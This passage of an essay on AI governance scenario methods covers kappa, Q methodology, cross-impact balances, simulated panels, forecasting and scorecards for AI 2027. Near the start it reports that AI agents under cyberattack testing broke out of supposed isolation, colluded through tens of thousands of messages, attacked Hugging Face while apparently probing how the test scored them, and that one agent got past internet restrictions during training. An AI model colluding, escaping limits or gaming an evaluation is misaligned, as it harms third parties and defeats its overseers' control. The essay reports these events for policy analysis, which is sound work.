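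A researcher could establish an effect by collecting each department's emergency plan before the exercise and the revised plan a year later, then asking the people who revised it why they made each change. Comparing these departments with similar ones that did not take part would help rule out other causes. This comparison matters especially for AI, because a real incident could easily prompt the same changes.

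### Comparison with the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

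The exercises had anticipated several features of this. Robot Insurgency was about AI agents that attack computer systems without anyone's orders. Participants in Ottawa had warned of "autonomous agent collusion", which fairly describes what the supposedly isolated agents did. Players in the game had to wait a week to learn who was responsible. The real attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

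One warning from the European games was that governments would depend on what a developer chose to share. In this case too, it was the company that had been running the agents that traced the attack to them. The company and METR each published a report, but not until more than a month after the attack.

But RAND's agents, unlike the real ones, spread around the world, took over physical machinery and had unknown motives. The real agents attacked a technology company, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Their attack also began during a test of dangerous abilities. If evaluators under the illustrative licensing plan examined AI systems only before release, they would miss an attack that began during the examination.

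The exercises deserve only modest credit for the similarities. Smith and colleagues chose the subject because people already regularly discussed cyberattacks by AI and loss of control as security risks. Across hundreds of games, some of the many imagined crises were likely to resemble a later event. A fair assessment would also require counting the crises that never happened and considering whether the players' preparations would have helped. The faster analysis of AI agents that players wanted probably would have helped, but a plan for neutralising dangerous robots would not have.

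The training pauses that followed fit the exercises less well. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

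Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a pause mainly as something governments would have to arrange together. In their Rogue ASI scenario, cautious companies lose to reckless ones, which leaves little room for a company to pause alone and resume later. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes pause without a treaty, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure. They don't show that it would stay paused while a competitor overtook it, which is what worried Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

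## Where does the approach lack quantitative rigour, and what would supply it?

Analysts who build scenarios from discourses rarely measure whether another reader would find the same discourses, whose views they have missed, or whether a scenario's parts fit together. They also seldom estimate how large a scenario's events would be, when they would happen, or how likely they are. Methods exist for all of these, but some take far more work than writing the scenarios.

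### Would another analyst read the texts the same way?

Suppose two coders read the same 100 passages and mark each one that treats AI as a threat to human survival. They agree on 80 passages, but they would have agreed on some of these even if both had guessed. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

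If each coder marks half the passages, they would agree on about half of all passages by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, so the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when a discourse is rare. If each coder marks only 10 of 100 passages, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and agreement on 80 passages gives a kappa of about −0.1. The coders have marked different passages and agree only on the 80 that neither marked.

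Barnett and colleagues reviewed scenarios in computing research, starting with 555 records. Two people screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.94, and one of them then screened the remaining 355 alone. The team excluded 436 records on their abstracts and 60 more after reading the full text. The high kappa shows that the screeners agreed about which papers belonged in the review, but that is easier to judge than the worldview behind a manifesto.

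Three members of the team then agreed on definitions for coding the remaining 59 papers. They found that computing researchers use scenarios for five purposes: to learn what stakeholders need, to help marginalised groups imagine technology, to provoke ethical reflection, to anticipate threats, and to explore reactions to a technology before its launch. Anticipating threats comes close to checking a government's plan, but none of the five is that task, so computing research offers little direct experience of the stress tests a ministry would want.

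A second coder roughly doubles the reading, and somebody has to write definitions clear enough for both coders to use. Even then, two people who trained together can make the same mistake. Kappa also can't be used to check the step from a metaphor to a set of institutions, because the analyst invents the institutions and there is no text to code.

### Which viewpoints has the analyst missed?

Most lists of AI discourses come from texts by prominent people, and researchers often choose the camps before they start reading. Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, instead derives the camps from how people rank a set of statements. Participants place each statement on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a fixed number of places at each point, so they cannot agree strongly with everything. The researcher then groups participants with similar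 rankings.

In this invented example, three people rank five statements from −2 to +2, using each score once.

| Statement | Engineer | Official | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should be able to halt the training of advanced AI | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Some mistakes with advanced AI could never be undone | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Anyone refused a benefit by AI should get a hearing from a person | 0 | 0 | +2 |
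| Delaying AI costs lives | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Markets will find the best uses for AI | −2 | −2 | +1 |

To compare two people, the researcher multiplies their scores for each statement, adds up the results and divides by 10, the total that two identical rankings would give. The correlation between the engineer and the official is 9/10 = 0.9, so they probably share a viewpoint. The shopkeeper's correlation is −0.6 with the engineer and −0.7 with the official. She trusts markets, as accelerationists do, but she most wants a right to a hearing, as critics of present harms do. An analyst who had chosen the usual camps in advance would have had none that fit her.

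A real Q study might have 40 people rank 40 statements, then use a statistical technique called factor analysis to group people with similar rankings, and interviews to explain the groups. Recruiting the participants takes weeks, especially if they include data workers or officials from poorer countries. Participants can rank only the statements they are given, so a religious objection to advanced AI will not appear unless somebody has written it down. Barnett and colleagues borrow a scale of participation that runs from consulting people to letting them own a project. An ordinary Q study only consults participants, but they could be more involved if they helped write the statements.

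Researchers usually pick participants for variety, so a Q study shows which viewpoints exist but not how many people hold them. Estimating those numbers would take a representative survey. For a stress test, knowing that a viewpoint exists may be enough, since leaving out a single discourse changed the government's choice in the earlier regret example.

### Do the parts of a scenario fit together?

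An analyst can use cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle set out in 2006, to check a scenario for internal consistency. Experts judge how strongly each state of one variable supports or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The table shows invented scores for three variables from the State race illustration. Each row gives the influence of one state on the others.

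| Influence of | States cooperate | States are rivals | Research is open | Research is secret | Testing is long | Testing is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States cooperate | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| States are rivals | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Research is open | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Research is secret | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Testing is long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
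| Testing is short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In one scenario, rival states keep their research secret but test their AI systems for a long time. Long testing gets −2 from rivalry and −1 from secrecy, a total of −3, while short testing gets +3. Short testing fits the rest of the scenario better, so the scenario is inconsistent. A scenario is consistent only if every variable is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. Just two of the eight combinations meet this test: cooperation with open research and long testing, and rivalry with secret research and short testing.

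A second analyst might argue that generals fear faulty weapons, so rivalry has the opposite effect on testing. Long testing would then score +2 − 1 = +1 and short testing −1. The future that previously failed would now pass, and the original State race would fail. The calculation shows what follows from each analyst's judgements, but not which analyst is right about generals.

The main drawback is the number of judgements required. The six two-valued variables used earlier to measure the distance between scenarios would need 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 scores. Fifteen variables with three states each would need 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890, and few experts would have the patience to discuss that many.

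### Can an AI model stand in for the experts?

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do this work by playing five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one answer on every item. The experts settled on 15 variables with three states each and gave every score a confidence level.

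A program then generated 10,000 possible paths to 2050 by varying the scores, more widely where the simulated experts were less confident, and adding random shocks. Next, the model simulated ten stakeholders, such as a trade unionist and an environmentalist, who chose one path from a shortlist of four. It then simulated three specialists, who turned that path into figures for energy models. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a reader can look up the reason given for any score. They estimate that the method takes days instead of months, and suggest it could help poorer regions that cannot afford expert panels.

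The chosen path reaches net-zero emissions with a limited role for hydrogen. This is weak evidence about Germany's future, partly because the stakeholders were instructed to prefer paths that reached net zero by 2050. Ross and Ross also warn that a set of states can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story. In the chosen path, the carbon price stays flat until 2040 and then jumps in 2045, when climate policy becomes stricter. A random draw in the program triggered the stricter policy, so nothing in the scenario explains its timing.

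A simulated panel mainly adds consistency. Five characters played by one model draw on the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts. This would help a little, although those models have probably learned from many of the same texts. The panel can still suggest an influence the analyst had overlooked, which she can then investigate.

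To find out whether simulated panels add evidence, researchers would have to compare the panels' scores with those of human experts or with what later happened. Ross and Ross do neither, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. A comparison with past events would be hard to trust, because the model's training data may include the outcomes.

The method is riskier for studying discourses than for studying energy because a model can imitate people who publish a lot, such as venture capitalists, more reliably than data workers, who publish almost nothing. It also creates a conflict of interest, since a simulated panel on AI licensing would rely on a model made by a company that the licence might bind.

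### Adding magnitudes and dates

Climate researchers have joined narratives to models more successfully than anyone else. In the 2010s they developed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five narratives of how the world might change by 2100, including one in which countries cooperate on sustainable development and another in which they turn inward and compete.

Demographers and economists converted each narrative into figures for population, education and income in every country. Other teams put these figures into models of energy, land use and emissions, and climate modellers calculated the resulting warming. World population reaches about 12.6 billion in 2100 under the regional rivalry narrative and about 7 billion under the sustainable one.

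The narratives contained no new climate policies, so researchers could add a policy and see how it fared. In the world of regional rivalry, none of the models could meet the strictest climate target in the original study. This quantitative stress test gave a result that nobody could have got from the narrative alone.

Turning words into figures still depends on judgement. Ross and Ross observe that modellers often rely heavily on their own interpretation, which can leave the figures only loosely connected to the story. They propose a table that gives each state a number in advance. For AI, an analyst might decide that "fast progress" means the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and "slow progress" means it doubles every twelve. Critics could then argue about the figures without guessing what the writer meant by "fast".

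The choice of the next model is less clear. RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes several that start from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when AI developers could afford as much computation as the human brain might need, and gave a median date of around 2050 for AGI. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to the review, the main contribution of Davidson's model was to expose its own assumptions, since whether it predicts gradual or sudden change depends largely on a disputed assumption about how fast AI automates research.

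These models have been tested much less than climate models. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's work. He credits her with nearly predicting the growth in spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. This error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, made the whole estimate inaccurate. She had said she was least certain of that assumption.

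The AI Futures Project's model is probably the most developed candidate for supplying the missing rigour. In August 2026, the group used it to estimate when AI companies would rather give up their human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The estimates were similar whether the group started from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. This is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters set many inputs by judgement and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

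Two features of the model suit policy testing. Its forecasts include no deliberate slowdown of AI development, so a user can add one and compare the results. The group has also started to simulate the leading company's training run, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that restrict computing power. For the illustrative licensing plan, a user could estimate how long a limit on training would delay the systems in Loss of control.

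A model of AI progress covers only part of such a scenario. The RAND review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it affects society. The gaps between these stages could be long or short. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A planner would need a second model of how AI spreads through hospitals and ministries, and nobody has laws like those of physics on which to base it.

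Sometimes a measurement would be more useful than a model. In the Loss of control scenario, pharmacies run out of insulin within two days of the shutdown. The analyst could ask a wholesaler how many days' supply pharmacies hold. In Entrenched harm, the analyst could roughly estimate the waiting time from the number of appeals and the number of clerks. Such checks take an afternoon, whereas the climate pathways took many modelling teams several years.

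### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every extra event also has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step plausible may still think the whole scenario is about 80% likely.

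Details make a scenario more persuasive because they supply causes. In a 1982 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every future with both an invasion and a break is also a future with a break.

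A scenario with an 11% probability can still matter for policy. Many other scenarios may lead to the same failure, and their probabilities add up if they cannot happen together. A plan may also fail long before the scenario ends. In Loss of control, the licensing plan first breaks down when companies hire away the people who know how to test AI. If that requires only two steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 64%, even if the hidden copies of AI systems at the end of the scenario are very unlikely. Planners should therefore ask for the probability of the conditions that would defeat their plan rather than that of the whole scenario.

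### Attaching forecasts to milestones

One way to get such probabilities is to ask many forecasters about separate milestones. The Foresight Institute did this for AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios developed through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. In the first, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools with little ability to act on their own. The second, called d/acc, describes decentralised, democratic development that favours defensive technologies. The institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to publish questions about important milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 in prizes.

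The launch announcement gives no forecasts, and the prizes rewarded the quality of people's comments, not the accuracy of their predictions. So the project shows how to connect a scenario to forecasts, but not yet whether the resulting forecasts are good. A reader also questioned whose views the scenarios reflected. According to the report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred the tool-based future, at least in the near term, but in the reader's survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. The reader conceded that a temporary ban might have been more popular.

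Separate forecasts of two events don't give the probability of a scenario that includes both. If two milestones each have a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0%, if each prevents the other, to 50%, if they always occur together. Forecasters therefore need conditional questions, such as how likely a treaty is if one country has already taken the lead. The RAND review recommends such questions because officials need to know how their own decisions would change the odds. Conditional questions take more work to answer, and a forecaster gets no score if the condition never comes true.

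The RAND review finds that several forecasting methods now give earlier dates for AGI. For example, the median date for machines that can do every task as well as people moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review also finds the field immature, with no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from and little independent checking of influential models. Forecasting platforms have a good record on short-term, well-defined questions, but this may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

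The review also deserves some caution, because its researchers did not search the literature systematically and language models wrote most of the first drafts. The researchers checked every citation and found that some of the papers the models cited didn't exist. The review is more useful as a guide to the methods than as a measure of what experts believe. Its main advice is to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build a plan around a single date. It also suggests triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks.

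### Grading a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that aimed at predictive accuracy and included enough dates and figures for readers to check. The group published its first grading of the predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

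Some predictions were far off. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the group estimated the real lead at no more than two months. The prediction for OpenAI's annual revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

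The overall score depends on how one combines the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each subject first to stop that subject from dominating. A simple average of the predictions would have given 75%, and their median 84%. One measure, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, had two possible scores because it had grown at 104% of the pace in the group's original model but at 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

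By August 2026, the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. This figure can't be compared directly with February's, because the group had also dropped some old predictions and changed how it estimated the effect of AI on research. It judged the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 mostly wrong, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The scenario's worst numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Predictions about politics and public opinion matter most for testing a governance plan, but models of computing power help little with them.

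The evidence changed again within three months. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was perhaps responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

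Grading forces scenario writers to face their mistakes, which is an improvement on scenarios that nobody can check. However, the group graded its own work, and other things matter besides pace. The scenario's most important claims are about what happens once AI can do AI research, and nobody could grade those in early 2026. As a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* remarked, a claim that a model is aligned with its makers' intentions is also much harder to grade than a claim about revenue.

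*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates eight major predictions from a well-known essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It judges three to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the verdicts easier for critics to check. Analysts who write scenarios from discourses could do the same, without claiming that any scenario is likely, by giving each one a few dated signposts and publishing a yearly record of which had appeared. The work is modest, but the analysts would have to continue it long after most funders have moved on.

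### When numbers would not help

Inayatullah designed causal layered analysis to open up alternative futures, so it would be unfair to fault it for not predicting the right one. A scenario in which accountancy firms operate like teaching hospitals can make an official question what firms owe their junior staff, even if no firm adopts the idea. Telling the official that the scenario has a 2% probability would add little to that questioning and might stop it.

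Reporting a single number can also hide a disputed choice. In the 2023 survey that gave 2047 as the median date for machines matching people at every task, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions sound similar, and a minister who hears only one date will not know how much the wording mattered. In Entrenched harm, the average waiting time falls while the seamstress waits 14 months. A ministry that measured success by the average would, by that choice, favour the applicants whom the software serves well over those it fails.

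Under deep uncertainty, there may also be no useful probability to estimate. The RAND review reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In one forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, so averaging their answers would give a probability that few of them believed.

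These are good reasons not to demand a probability for every scenario, but the method's supporters also make claims about the present that can be measured. Researchers could find out this year whether different discourses lead analysts to write different futures, and whether officials write better plans after using the scenarios. Supporters who recommend the method to governments should be willing to have both claims tested.

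### Measuring whether the futures differ

The earlier distance calculation compared scenarios written by a single analyst, so it could not separate the discourse's influence from the analyst's own habits. A better test would have several people work from each discourse. For example, researchers could give 20 analysts the same instructions and randomly assign five to each of four discourses. Coders who didn't know which discourse an analyst had used would then describe each scenario with the same variables, and the researchers would report the coders' agreement as kappa.

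The 20 scenarios would form 190 pairs, 40 from the same discourse and 150 from different ones. If, out of six variables, scenarios from the same discourse differed on an average of 1.5 and scenarios from different discourses on 3, the discourse would have made a substantial difference. If the averages were 2.8 and 3, most of the variety would have come from the analysts, and a government could have got almost as much variety by asking several people to work from one discourse.

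The researchers should choose variables that matter to real governance plans before anyone starts writing. They should also tell all the analysts whether to write a hoped-for or a feared future, since otherwise they might mistake a difference in mood for a difference between discourses. With twenty analysts working three days each, the work would take 60 days of skilled labour, about as much as a modest consultancy project.

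### Testing whether plans improve

The study of departments' emergency plans suggested earlier would show whether an exercise changed those plans, but not whether it improved them. To find out whether scenarios built from discourses improve plans, researchers need to compare these scenarios with the alternatives a government would otherwise use.

1. Recruit 60 teams of three officials. Give every team the same draft licensing law, the same background papers and two days to revise it.
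2. Assign the teams at random to three groups of 20. The first group uses scenarios built from discourses and the second uses scenarios built from variables. The third gets no scenarios, only instructions to find as many faults in the law as possible.
3. Before the teams begin, ask separate writers who have seen neither set of scenarios to describe a dozen events that the law might face. Keep these secret from the teams.
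4. Have judges score how well each revised law would cope with each event, without knowing which group wrote it. Several judges should score every law, so that the researchers can measure their agreement.
5. Publish the scoring rules and the main comparison in advance, so that nobody can pick a favourable result afterwards.

The third group represents the competent critic that any scenario method has to compete with. It needs the full two days, because otherwise an improvement that came from the extra time might be credited to the scenarios. The judges should also look for new faults and estimate each law's cost, since a team could cope with every event by adding rules that no government could afford to enforce.

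The secret events are only a substitute for the future, and the judges could share the blind spots of the people who wrote the events. The researchers could therefore keep the revised laws for two years and score them again against real AI incidents. This would be a fairer test, although two years might provide too few incidents to show a difference between the groups.

The most serious practical problem is sample size. With 20 teams in each group, the study would reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 teams per group, or 576 officials in all. Few governments would release that many people for two days, so the first studies would probably have to use graduate students or retired officials, who may revise a law differently from people who have to live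 with it.

Some of the secret events should involve people who reject the law's purpose, such as engineers who answer evaluators' questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Scenarios built from discourses ought to help most with these events, because the scenarios start from what people believe. If teams that used the scenarios did no better on these events than teams without them, a ministry would get more from spending its money on good critics.
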